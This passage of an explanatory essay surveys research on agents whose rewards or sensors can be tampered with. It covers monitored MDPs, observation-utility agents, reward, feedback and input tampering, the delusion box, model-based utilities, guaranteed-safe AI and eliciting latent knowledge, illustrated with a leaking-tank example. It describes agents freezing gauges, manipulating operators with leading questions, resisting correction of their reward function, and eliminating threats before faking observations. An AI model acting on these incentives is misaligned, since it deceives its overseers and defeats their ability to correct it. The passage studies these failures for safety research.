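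If some rewards can never be seen, no amount of exploration is enough. Parisi and colleagues call two problems indistinguishable if, under every policy, the agent's observations have the same probabilities in both. They call a problem unsolvable if no single policy is best in every problem indistinguishable from it. Kosoy's two-valve problem is unsolvable in the same sense. For unsolvable problems, Parisi and colleagues suggest the policy that does best if the unseen rewards are as bad as possible, which matches the decision to count untestable soil as contaminated.

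*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that spends some episodes trying to observe rewards it hasn't yet seen, because pure pessimism would stop the agent from investigating anything. In the remaining episodes, it assumes the worst about whatever is still unseen. In one test world, some squares carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never observe, and the other rewards were visible only 5% of the time even with monitoring on. The algorithm learned to avoid those squares and reach the goal, while the best earlier method kept walking over them. The new algorithm did better than that method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five.

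Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first bound on how long such learning takes. The number of steps on which the agent may fall noticeably short of the best cautious policy grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. Halving the chance of a successful inspection therefore doubles the bound, and a simpler version of the problem shows that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. Because the agent is cautious, it will settle for the gold bars it can see even when an unobservable action leads to a treasure chest, and more learning can't change this.

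An agent can be less pessimistic if it generalises from what it has seen, much as Carnap applied a law about wood to the burnt match. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it saw its rewards only in the left half. By the formal definition, the task is unsolvable, since watering might be harmful on the right. Using a neural network trained on rewards from the left half, the robot still watered the plants on both sides about equally well, which succeeded because the plants on the right were the same as those on the left.

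They then put cacti in the right half, where watering them carried a penalty the robot never saw. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it watered them about as often as the other plants. The generalisation was wrong here, and nothing the robot observed could have corrected it.

In a final experiment, the robot could see the penalty for watering cacti on the left but met new kinds of plant on the right. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and had the robot plan for the least favourable of ten drawn from these. It watered the new plants much less than the ordinary robot did, down to about a fifth as often for the kind the ordinary robot watered most, and it watered familiar plants slightly more. This works to the extent that the models' predictions differ for plants they weren't trained on. If all 500 had wrongly predicted a reward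 for watering a new plant, the robot would have watered it.

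## What do observation-utility agents fix, and what do they leave open?

The plant-watering robots learned from a reward they could see only part of the time. Instead of learning from a reward, an observation-utility agent scores predicted histories with its own utility function. In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning agents would often act in conflict with people's goals because their only goal is to receive reward. Scoring histories directly removes an agent's reason to rewrite its own scoring function, but the agent still has a reason to freeze a gauge.

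### Three ways to score a plan

Dewey compared three kinds of agent. Each considers every complete history $h$ that might follow if it takes action $a$ after the history so far, $h_t$, and weights it by its probability $P(h \mid h_t, a)$. The agents differ only in what they multiply this probability by. In lightly adapted notation, the scores are:

| Agent | Score of action $a$ |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | $\sum_h P(h \mid h_t, a)\,(r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H)$ |
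| Observation-utility agent | $\sum_h P(h \mid h_t, a)\,U(h)$ |
| Value learner | $\sum_h P(h \mid h_t, a)\,\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$ |

The rewards $r_{t+1}, \dots, r_H$ reach the agent from outside, as part of its observations, whereas the utility function $U$ is part of the agent, and the designers write it in advance. The value learner is for designers who can't do that. It considers many possible utility functions and weights each by $P(U \mid h)$, the probability that $U$ is the right one given the history. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, so the drone should update its utility function when it learns where the customer is.

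### Why the agent leaves its scoring function alone

Suppose a program awards the tank's agent one point for every day without an alarm, over a hundred days. A reward maximiser receives the points from the program each day. An observation-utility agent runs the same program on the histories it predicts. Ignoring costs and the time each plan takes, the two agents would score the available plans as follows:

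| Plan | Reward maximiser | Observation-utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the tank | 98 | 98 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 |
| Rewrite the program to award a point every day, then do nothing | 100 | 40 |
| Freeze the gauge | 100 | 100 |
| Drain the overflow into the soil | 98 | 98 |

The agents disagree only about rewriting the program:

1. Both predict that the tank will spill and that the alarm will sound on 60 of the hundred days.
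2. The reward maximiser adds up the points it expects to receive. The rewritten program will award one every day, so the total is 100.
3. The observation-utility agent runs the program as it is now on the predicted history. The present program counts 40 days without an alarm, so the total is 40.
4. Repairing the tank scores 98, so the observation-utility agent has no reason to rewrite the program.

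The same reasoning covers any replacement function $U'$. Let $V_U(\pi)$ be the expected value of $U$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_U$ be the best policy by that standard. If the agent adopts $U'$, it will later follow $\pi_{U'}$ instead. But no policy beats $\pi_U$ by the standard of $U$, so

$$V_U(\pi_{U'}) \le V_U(\pi_U).$$

The agent therefore can't expect to gain from the change unless it has some other effect that increases $U$. For example, someone might pay the agent to make the change.

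The alignment researcher Abram Demski describes the difference as one between using a function and mentioning it. A reward maximiser maximises "the function in the utility module", whatever it is at the time, whereas an observation-utility agent maximises the function itself. Similarly, an employee who has to please "the manager" might try to get a more lenient manager appointed, but that wouldn't help an employee who has to please Maria, the present manager.

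The 5% rule already has this protection if the agent applies the present rule to its forecasts. A plan that raises the limit to 100% tomorrow must still meet today's 5% limit. The protection disappears if the designer instead tells the agent to choose plans that the checking program will approve, because the agent could then satisfy the instruction by changing the program.

### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the input

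Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by the part of the reward process the agent interferes with. In the 2021 revision of their paper, they count feedback tampering as one way of tampering with the reward function. This section discusses it separately because scoring plans with the present reward function addresses it less completely than other kinds of reward-function tampering.

| What the agent changes | Example | Does scoring with the present function remove the motive? |
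|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Rewriting the program that awards points | Yes, under some assumptions |
| The feedback that updates the function | Avoiding an operator who would correct the program | Only if the agent also ignores future updates when it plans |
| The input to the function | Freezing the gauge | No |

They analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its diamonds.

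For a reward maximiser, one causal path runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function and then to tomorrow's reward. This path disappears if the agent scores the future with today's function, because tomorrow's function then has no direct effect on the score. Another path, from the action to the condition of the gauge, then to its reading and the score, remains because today's function still takes tomorrow's reading as its input. The diagrams can prove that a motive is absent but not that one is present, since an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

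There is also a longer path, on which tomorrow's reward function affects tomorrow's actions, which affect the state of the world, which affects today's score. It can give the agent a reason to protect its function from correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function pays for rocks by mistake. The user corrects it if the agent passes the user's square, and two other squares let the agent switch the payments itself. They work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

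- A standard reward maximiser makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both.
- An agent that scores plans with its present function, and takes into account how a new function would change its later behaviour, stays away from the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that scores plans with its present function, but plans as if that function would always control its actions, neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. It ends up gathering diamonds, as the designers intended.

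Observation-utility agents can therefore be hard to correct. If an operator types 50% instead of 5% into the tank rule, an agent that anticipates the correction may try to prevent it. The last agent in the list avoids this by planning with a deliberately false assumption about its own future. It also relies on nobody else reacting to the contents of its reward function. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to persuade them to cooperate.

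### Learning the utility function

Wireheading means gaining reward by interfering with whatever produces it. Scoring with the present function solves what Demski calls the *easy problem* of wireheading. The *hard problem* arises when nobody can write down the right function and put it inside the agent. For example, the designers may want the agent to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy.

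Dewey's value learner is an attempt at this, but it depends heavily on how the designers define $P(U \mid h)$, because the agent can influence the history. Suppose the tank's agent doesn't know whether the operators care about the soil, and thinks there is an 80% chance they do. Repairing the tank is worth 0.9 either way, because the repair costs something. Draining the overflow is worth 1 if the operators don't care about the soil and 0 if they do. The agent can ask the operators a neutral question, which they will answer truthfully, or a leading question, to which they will always answer that they don't care.

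If $P(U \mid h)$ treats every answer as settling the matter, the agent expects a score of 1 from asking the leading question and draining. The neutral question gives only

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.92,$$

so the agent manipulates the operators. But if $P(U \mid h)$ reflects the fact that an answer to the leading question is worthless as evidence, draining after that answer scores 0.2 and repairing scores 0.9. The neutral question is then the best choice.

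*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents have a motive to influence which values they learn, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Everitt and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, an agent that learns the intended reward function directly, as a fixed fact it can't change, has a motive only to make the user's data more informative. Even this motive might lead the agent to forcefully interrogate the user.

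The designers also have to supply the link between the data and the intended function, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn the link from experience. If the designers assume that people always answer sincerely, the agent may treat the answer to the leading question as good evidence. Similarly, Demski doubts that Dewey's approach solves the hard problem, because it isn't obvious how to set up the uncertainty correctly.

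The easy problem can also turn into the hard one. Demski imagines an agent that has to do whatever an ideal version of human society would decide after long deliberation. The agent can't simulate that society, so it has to estimate the decision. It may then realise that the society would build a simulation of the real world with a copy of the agent inside, and that the copy could break out and take over the deliberations. The agent's choices would then affect what its utility function turns out to be, and it could make its values easy to satisfy. Demski tentatively suggests that an agent should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function.

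### The delusion box

The observation-utility agent still gets 100 points in the table of scores for freezing the gauge, two more than for repairing the tank. The utility function counts quiet days in the predicted history, and a frozen gauge produces 100 of them. Draining the tank still scores the same as repairing it. As with the 5% rule, better forecasting would not help, because the function doesn't score the spill itself.

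Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme case of sensor tampering. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent that lets the agent choose its own observations. At each step the world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The function $d_t$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and assumed that each had explored enough to consider the box sufficiently likely to exist.

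| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged by its observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent matters most here. It has no reward signal, and its utility is a fixed function of its observations, which makes it an observation-utility agent. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal has $n$ steps, and meeting the goal honestly takes $l$ steps. If the agent believes the box exists with probability $p$, programming the box is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n}$, while acting honestly is worth $2^{-l}$.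 The agent will use the box once

$$p > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

If a fake success takes three steps and a real one takes ten, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to show itself a sequence so simple that it never makes an error. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers not to use the box, because it wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can and learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to general intelligence. It has a reason to keep the gauge working but none to prevent the tank from spilling, and it might even cause a spill to see what happens.

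These results are less secure than theorems, because Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal style. But for the goal-seeking agent, the main idea is simple enough to be convincing: a function that depends only on observations gives a fake success the same value as a real one.

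Ring and Orseau also mention that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, would use the box. Everitt and colleagues credit Schmidhuber with the idea of scoring simulated futures with the present function. A design that protects the function from the agent can thus leave the input unprotected. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also treats the two problems separately, covering agents that subvert their evidence or reward and leaving agents that modify themselves to a companion paper.

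An agent sometimes has a reason to keep its sensors accurate, because it needs the information. The reinforcement learning agent can replace only its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, but the goal-seeking agent may have to blind itself to fake its goal. That is dangerous if something in the world could threaten the agent. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent whose code others can change might first hide, eliminate threats or negotiate, and use the box only once it is safe. The tank's agent might similarly wait to freeze the gauge until it has made sure that nobody can repair it. Everitt and colleagues add that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the reward function and the agent use different sensors. An agent that steers by a camera loses no information it needs when it freezes a gauge that only the reward function uses.

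### Can a better utility function solve the problem?

The goal-seeking agent's utility function does not take the agent's actions as input, but Dewey's $U(h)$ takes the whole interaction history, including the command that froze the gauge. The designers could therefore choose a function that gives a low score to any history containing that command.

*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects to a similar proposal for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises the rewards in its observations. It argues that extending the utility function to the entire sequence of actions and observations doesn't really solve the problem, because the function still depends on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside. The function's inputs are limited in this way, but if the designers know exactly how the environment works, they can write a function of that sequence that makes the agent as safe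 as possible.

Let $P(B \mid h)$ be the probability that a harm in the set $B$ has occurred, given the history $h$. Define

$$U(h) = 1 - P(B \mid h).$$

The expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,U(h) = 1 - \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,P(B \mid h) = 1 - P_\pi(B),$$

so an agent that maximises $U$ minimises the chance of harm. The same $U$ works for every policy. Once the history records what the agent did, the policy that led it to do so gives no further information about the hidden state. A hundred quiet days score close to 1 if they follow a repair and close to 0 if they follow the command to freeze the gauge.

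To calculate $P(B \mid h)$, however, the designers need to know how actions change the hidden state and how the state produces the readings. If they don't know that switching off a certain heater also freezes the gauge, their formula will score the quiet days that follow as safe. If they don't know where the drain valve leads, they can at best average over the possibilities. The function takes only observations and actions as inputs, but its assessment of harm depends entirely on a model of the hidden state.

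An early draft of Dewey's paper contains a more general result, which is that any agent can be written as an observation-utility agent. Take an agent whose action after each history is $A(h_t)$, and let

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } A \text{ would take,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that maximises this function does exactly what $A$ does, whether $A$ repairs the tank or freezes the gauge. Critics have called the construction trivial, because calculating the utility requires working out what $A$ would do, so the utility function adds nothing. That is a fair objection to using the construction to explain behaviour. But it still shows that we can't tell whether an agent is safe from the fact that it is an observation-utility agent, because its safety depends entirely on $U$.

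Everitt and colleagues propose history-based rewards against input tampering, which work in the same way, and they equate maximising such rewards with Dewey's observation-utility maximisation. Their example is another version of the rocks and diamonds world, in which the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick fake diamonds on its camera lens. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and then going there. A history-based reward can prevent this if the agent receives it only for taking one step up and one step right, then stopping. These steps push the diamond into the goal area, but the agent gets no reward for any other solution.

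A more useful reward would be high for many ways of completing the task and low for faked completions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult when the agent can influence how its observations relate to the task. History-based rewards also don't stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function no longer determines the agent's reward once a new one is in place. Designers need to combine them with another method, such as using the current reward function to score plans.

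Demski also divides the delusion box problem into an easy and a hard part. The easy part is handling a box that the agent's model represents correctly. A utility function defined over that model, instead of over the observations, assigns no value to what the box shows the agent. The hard part is that nobody can give the agent a perfect model of the world, so there may be other ways to produce false observations that the model doesn't represent as false. Demski calls these "generalized delusion boxes" and leaves open how to guarantee that an agent avoids them.

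### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

Dewey wrote that reinforcement learners act, by definition, to maximise the rewards they expect to observe. A critic of Demski's distinction between the easy and hard problems of wireheading objected that this misunderstands reinforcement learning, and that both problems rest on the same mistake. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the resulting system may want to make diamonds, say, and have no interest in the reward that shaped it. Alexander Turner has argued more generally that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* makes the more cautious claim that current training methods don't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function.

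In reply, Demski agreed that Dewey was wrong to make reward-seeking a matter of definition, but argued that the feedback can't discourage a system that does seek reward. A system that accurately models whatever produces its reward will always predict the reward at least as well as an equally capable system that models the intended task. For example, training on the tank's alarms can't favour an agent that cares about spills over one that cares about alarms, because the second agent gets more reward whenever the alarms don't match the spills.

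The critic answered that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content. If an agent comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, later rewards might barely change what it values. Demski disagreed, with low confidence. He suspected that the order in which a neural network sees its training data makes little difference, though perhaps more in reinforcement learning than in language models. The critic thought this claim was too broad, because an agent that valued diamonds could discover its training process and set its own learning rate to zero, so that no later reward would change it.

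Dewey's argument doesn't show what goals any particular trained system will have. Everitt and colleagues avoid the issue by defining a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal, so their results apply only to systems that fit the definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual systems tamper with their sensors or rewards.

Whether a planner cares about reward matters less for a constraint on predicted observations. The 5% rule permits the plan with the frozen gauge either way. An agent that wanted to prevent spills would still reject the plan, but it would do so because of that goal, with no help from the rule.

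Demski also thinks formal models would be useful even if training produced good values by some other route. For example, designers might try to train away wireheading by penalising an agent whenever it interferes with its reward circuitry. Someone who has tried to define the desired behaviour is more likely to notice that this penalty leaves the agent free to manipulate the people who give the rewards.

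## Can the constraint be written over the hidden state instead?

The 5% rule permits freezing the gauge and draining the overflow because it limits alarms, and these plans set off few of them. A designer could instead limit the probability that the tank spills or the soil becomes contaminated. An agent under such a hidden-state constraint would:

1. use the history so far to infer how the plant works and what state it is in
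2. predict the hidden states that would follow from each plan
3. discard any plan whose predicted probability of harm is above the limit

If $B$ now stands for the harmful sequences of future states, a plan $\pi$ passes after the history $h_t$ when

$$P_\pi(s_{t+1:H} \in B \mid h_t) \le 0.05.$$

Suppose the agent doesn't know at first where the drain valve leads, and gives equal chances to bare soil and a sealed basin. (These numbers are invented too.) Last year an operator opened the valve briefly and then sampled the soil, which had been clean until then. The sample was dirty. If contaminated soil gives a dirty sample 95% of the time and clean soil does so 1% of the time, the probability that the valve leads to soil is now

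$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

The operators have since cleaned the soil. The agent compares its four plans:

| Plan | Predicted alarm days | Predicted probability of harm | Passes a 5% limit on alarms? | Passes a 5% limit on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the tank | 2% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze the gauge | 0% | 100% | Yes | No |
| Drain the overflow | 2% | 99% | Yes | No |
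| Do nothing | 60% | 100% | No | No |

The repair carries a small risk of spilling some liquid. Freezing the gauge fails because, in the agent's model, it changes the reading but not the fault, so the quiet readings that follow are not evidence against a spill.

If nobody had sampled the soil, the agent would have put the chance of contamination from draining at 50%, and the plan would still have failed the constraint. But if the agent had also started from an incorrect drawing of the plant and put that chance at only 0.1%, draining would have passed easily.

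### Utilities and rewards that depend on a model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a similar approach for utility functions in *Model-based Utility Functions*, as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Caring for dogs inspired the idea. He could not see the dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he heard no noise. He wanted them to be happy, not merely to look or sound happy.

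The agent first picks the most probable model of its environment given the history $h$, and then scores the hidden states of that model:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname*{argmax}_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z).$$

Here $q$ is a candidate model, $\rho(q)$ is its probability before any evidence, and $z$ is a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility of a history is therefore an average over what might really have happened. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such a function has to take the whole history as input, because the agent infers the model from all of it.

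Hibbard tested the idea on two small examples. In one, a hidden on/off variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the variable's present value. It has one sensor, which it can override to show any value. If it watches the sensor, it matches the variable on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

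This supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. In both of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns points by guessing a variable it can't influence, so an accurate sensor is useful. The tank's agent has to change the hidden state instead. It gains nothing by freezing the gauge, since that doesn't make a spill any less likely in its model, but it may not gain much by keeping the gauge working either. Hibbard acknowledges a related exception, that an agent in a deterministic world no longer needs its observations once it has learned an accurate model.

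The agent's model also has to be right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

Everitt and colleagues study a version for reinforcement learning called belief-based rewards, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input instead of the latest observation. They conclude that this removes the motive to tamper with the input, but only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. If it doesn't, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets.

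A belief state can be misread because it is just a list of numbers. One model might represent 90% confidence that the tank is sound as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If further training turns the first model into the second, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues avoid that motive the same way they did for changes to the reward function, by having the agent plan as if its present model would always control its actions.

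The belief state also contains limited information. Developers usually train a model to predict observations, and Everitt and colleagues note that this training rewards keeping track of the task only if some possible future observation would reveal how the task is going. In their rocks and diamonds world, the agent can clear the fake diamonds off its lens and see the real ones again, so remembering where the real ones are helps the model predict what the agent would see. If someone might unfreeze the tank's gauge later, the model likewise needs to track the liquid level to predict the reading. The training does not reward it for tracking the condition of soil that nobody will ever sample.

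### Safety specifications with proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious programme for constraints of this kind. It describes a family of designs in which a *world model* predicts how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The designs include a world model because people usually care about outcomes, and without one a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. A world model also lets designers define harm in terms of variables that nobody observes, or even how a group of wise people would judge the outcome.

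For the tank, a designer could write "the soil never becomes contaminated" as a formula, and the verifier would try to prove that a plan satisfies it. The proof would apply only to the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% a day, the bound over a hundred days is about 90%. Guaranteeing 95% over the same period would require an error rate of at most about 0.05% a day.

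Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked. Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets rank near the bottom. The middle of the ranking includes formulas in probabilistic logic that rely on neural networks to connect human concepts, such as "contaminated", to physical states. A specification of everything people might want in every context ranks at the top. A proof about "contaminated" in the middle case is only as good as how accurately the network identifies contaminated physical states. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

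They also suggest hardware that reveals tampering, such as a sensor that erases its secret keys if anyone interferes with it. A gauge built this way could no longer produce valid readings after someone froze its circuits, but foam in the tank could still cause a false reading.

A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world that can be modelled. The last reply is weaker for side effects, because an agent only needs a good model of what could make its plan fail. It could drain the tank reliably without modelling the soil contamination that results.

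Since then, researchers have made progress on parts of the programme, and roboticists have tried safety filters that act on learned hidden states. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to learned models whose simplification error can be measured, and to methods that guarantee a new policy is a safe improvement on the old one. It argues for combining such methods in agents that build a formally checkable model as they learn, but this combination is still mostly a plan. Measuring a model's error also takes data, and gauge readings alone can't reveal errors in how the model represents the soil.

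*Towards Safe World Models* describes how a learned model can leave out variables that matter for safety. Some planners, such as MuZero, a game-playing system that learns its own model, represent only the information needed to predict rewards and choose good moves. They can therefore represent two histories identically even when the histories differ in something the planner needs to act safely.

### Two models with the same predictions

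The tank's agent rejected draining because of a soil sample. Suppose instead that nobody has ever sampled the soil and that the agent has no way to do so. Consider two models that contain the same three hidden variables, which are the liquid level, the condition of the gauge and the condition of the soil:

- In model $M_1$, opening the drain valve contaminates the soil.
- In model $M_2$, opening the drain valve leaves the soil clean.

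Everything else about the models is the same, and neither the level nor the gauge depends on the soil. As with the two plants whose drain pipes led to different places, every interaction history is equally likely under both, whatever the policy. By Bayes' rule, no history can then favour one model over the other:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid h)}{P(M_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid M_1)}{P(h \mid M_2)} \cdot \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

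An agent that starts by thinking the models equally likely will still think so after a million days. The hidden-state constraint forbids draining if the agent uses $M_1$ and permits it if the agent uses $M_2$. Training for predictive accuracy can't help choose between the models, because they are equally accurate.

A third model, $M_3$, leaves out the soil and still predicts every reading just as well. It resembles the theories that Craig's theorem produces, which keep every observable consequence and drop the hidden terms. A limit on the probability of contaminated soil therefore cannot be applied to $M_3$.

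Labels are a separate problem. If we swap the names of the soil's two conditions in $M_1$, so that "clean" refers to contaminated soil, the model makes the same predictions as before. This remains true even if people start sampling the soil, because the state that produces dirty samples produces them whatever it is called. Sampling lets a designer notice the mistake, however, by checking which label goes with dirty samples. Without samples, the designer needs some other way to find out what the variable stands for.

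### When the agent's concepts change

Even a correct label may stop working when the agent improves its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an *ontology* is the set of states and objects in the agent's model. In the paper's example, an agent uses classical physics to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, the meaning of its goal is no longer obvious. The tank's agent would have a similar problem if it learned that the "contamination" in its model was really two chemicals, only one of them harmful.

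Defining the goal by the agent's observations avoids the crisis, because the agent can change its model without changing its sensors. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since observations are only a proxy for the changes in the world that people care about.

De Blanc instead suggests translating the goal. Let $U$ be a utility function on the states of the old model, and let $\phi$ translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with $\phi$ and averaging $U$ over the resulting distribution. To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible on what each action does and what the sensors would show.

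In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end but cannot tell the middle positions apart. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched each old end with the same end in the new model and split the new central position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent's new goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

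The search had a lot of information to use because the agent could see both ends. The tank's agent can't see the soil, so only how actions change the soil's condition could guide the translation. If the new model is $M_2$, in which draining does nothing to the soil, that guidance is missing too. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that the difficulty begins with human concepts. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are hidden variables in their own models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. Some of these variables may correspond to nothing real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it is unclear what an AI should do for them, since there are no ghosts. Yet people also care about how things really are, not just about their own estimates.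 Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

Wentworth describes an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include mass graves but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people mainly want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can't predict all the effects of an AI's actions, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as a premodern thinker could hardly have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

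An AI that uses people's model of the world may therefore predict poorly, but the things people care about may not appear in a better model. Soil contamination is a relatively easy case, because chemists agree on what it is and know how to test for it. The problem is more serious for a constraint against "harm" in general.

### Asking a model what it knows

A designer might avoid labelling the variables by training the model to answer questions about them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and then searching for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions may tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering even though the cameras don't show it, and the paper made the problem of training the model to report that information well known.

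The main example is a vault that guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and makes the camera falsely show it still in place. To ask the system whether the diamond is still there, the designers train a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They can train it only on questions that people have answered.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises two simple ways for a reporter to answer these questions correctly. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor internally represents, and a *human simulator* reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available.

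| What happens | What a human judge concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

If training includes only cases like those in the top two rows, the reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They differ only in the bottom row, which is the most important case.

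Adding harder cases may make things worse, because people supply the answers to those too. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and a faked picture fools them on ten. The human simulator matches all 1,000 answers, but the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator. If the designers remove the doubtful questions, the two are merely tied again.

The same thing can happen with the tank if a designer forbids any plan for which the reporter predicts a spill. If the reporter is a human simulator that judges by the gauge, its answer depends only on the predicted readings, so the constraint again covers only observations and would allow the plan with the frozen gauge.

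Christiano argues in the abstract of a talk, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that solving the most straightforward cases would go much of the way towards safe deployment. In these cases it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to describe it to a person, so the problem of ghosts doesn't arise. The abstract's example is a video model that computes the positions and speeds of objects because this helps it predict the next frame.

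That example also suggests that eliciting latent knowledge is more promising against sensor tampering than against unobserved damage. A frozen gauge gives different readings from a working one, so a predictor needs to represent whether the gauge is frozen, and a reporter has something to find. If no reading ever depends on the soil, the predictor may contain no information about it, and even a perfect direct translator would have nothing to report about the soil.

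### Does simplicity pick out the right model?

One proposed answer is to prefer the simplest model that fits the data. Hibbard's other example shows how this can reveal a hidden variable. The agent sees two lights that go on and off in a pattern that usually repeats every seven steps. Two lights have only four combinations, so they can't produce a seven-step pattern without more memory. The agent can override what it sees for a few steps, and when it stops, the pattern usually resumes at the right place, so the memory must be outside the agent. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of short rules and starting values for three on/off variables, one of them unseen. Only one set of rules produced the pattern, apart from a version that listed the same two inputs in the opposite order.

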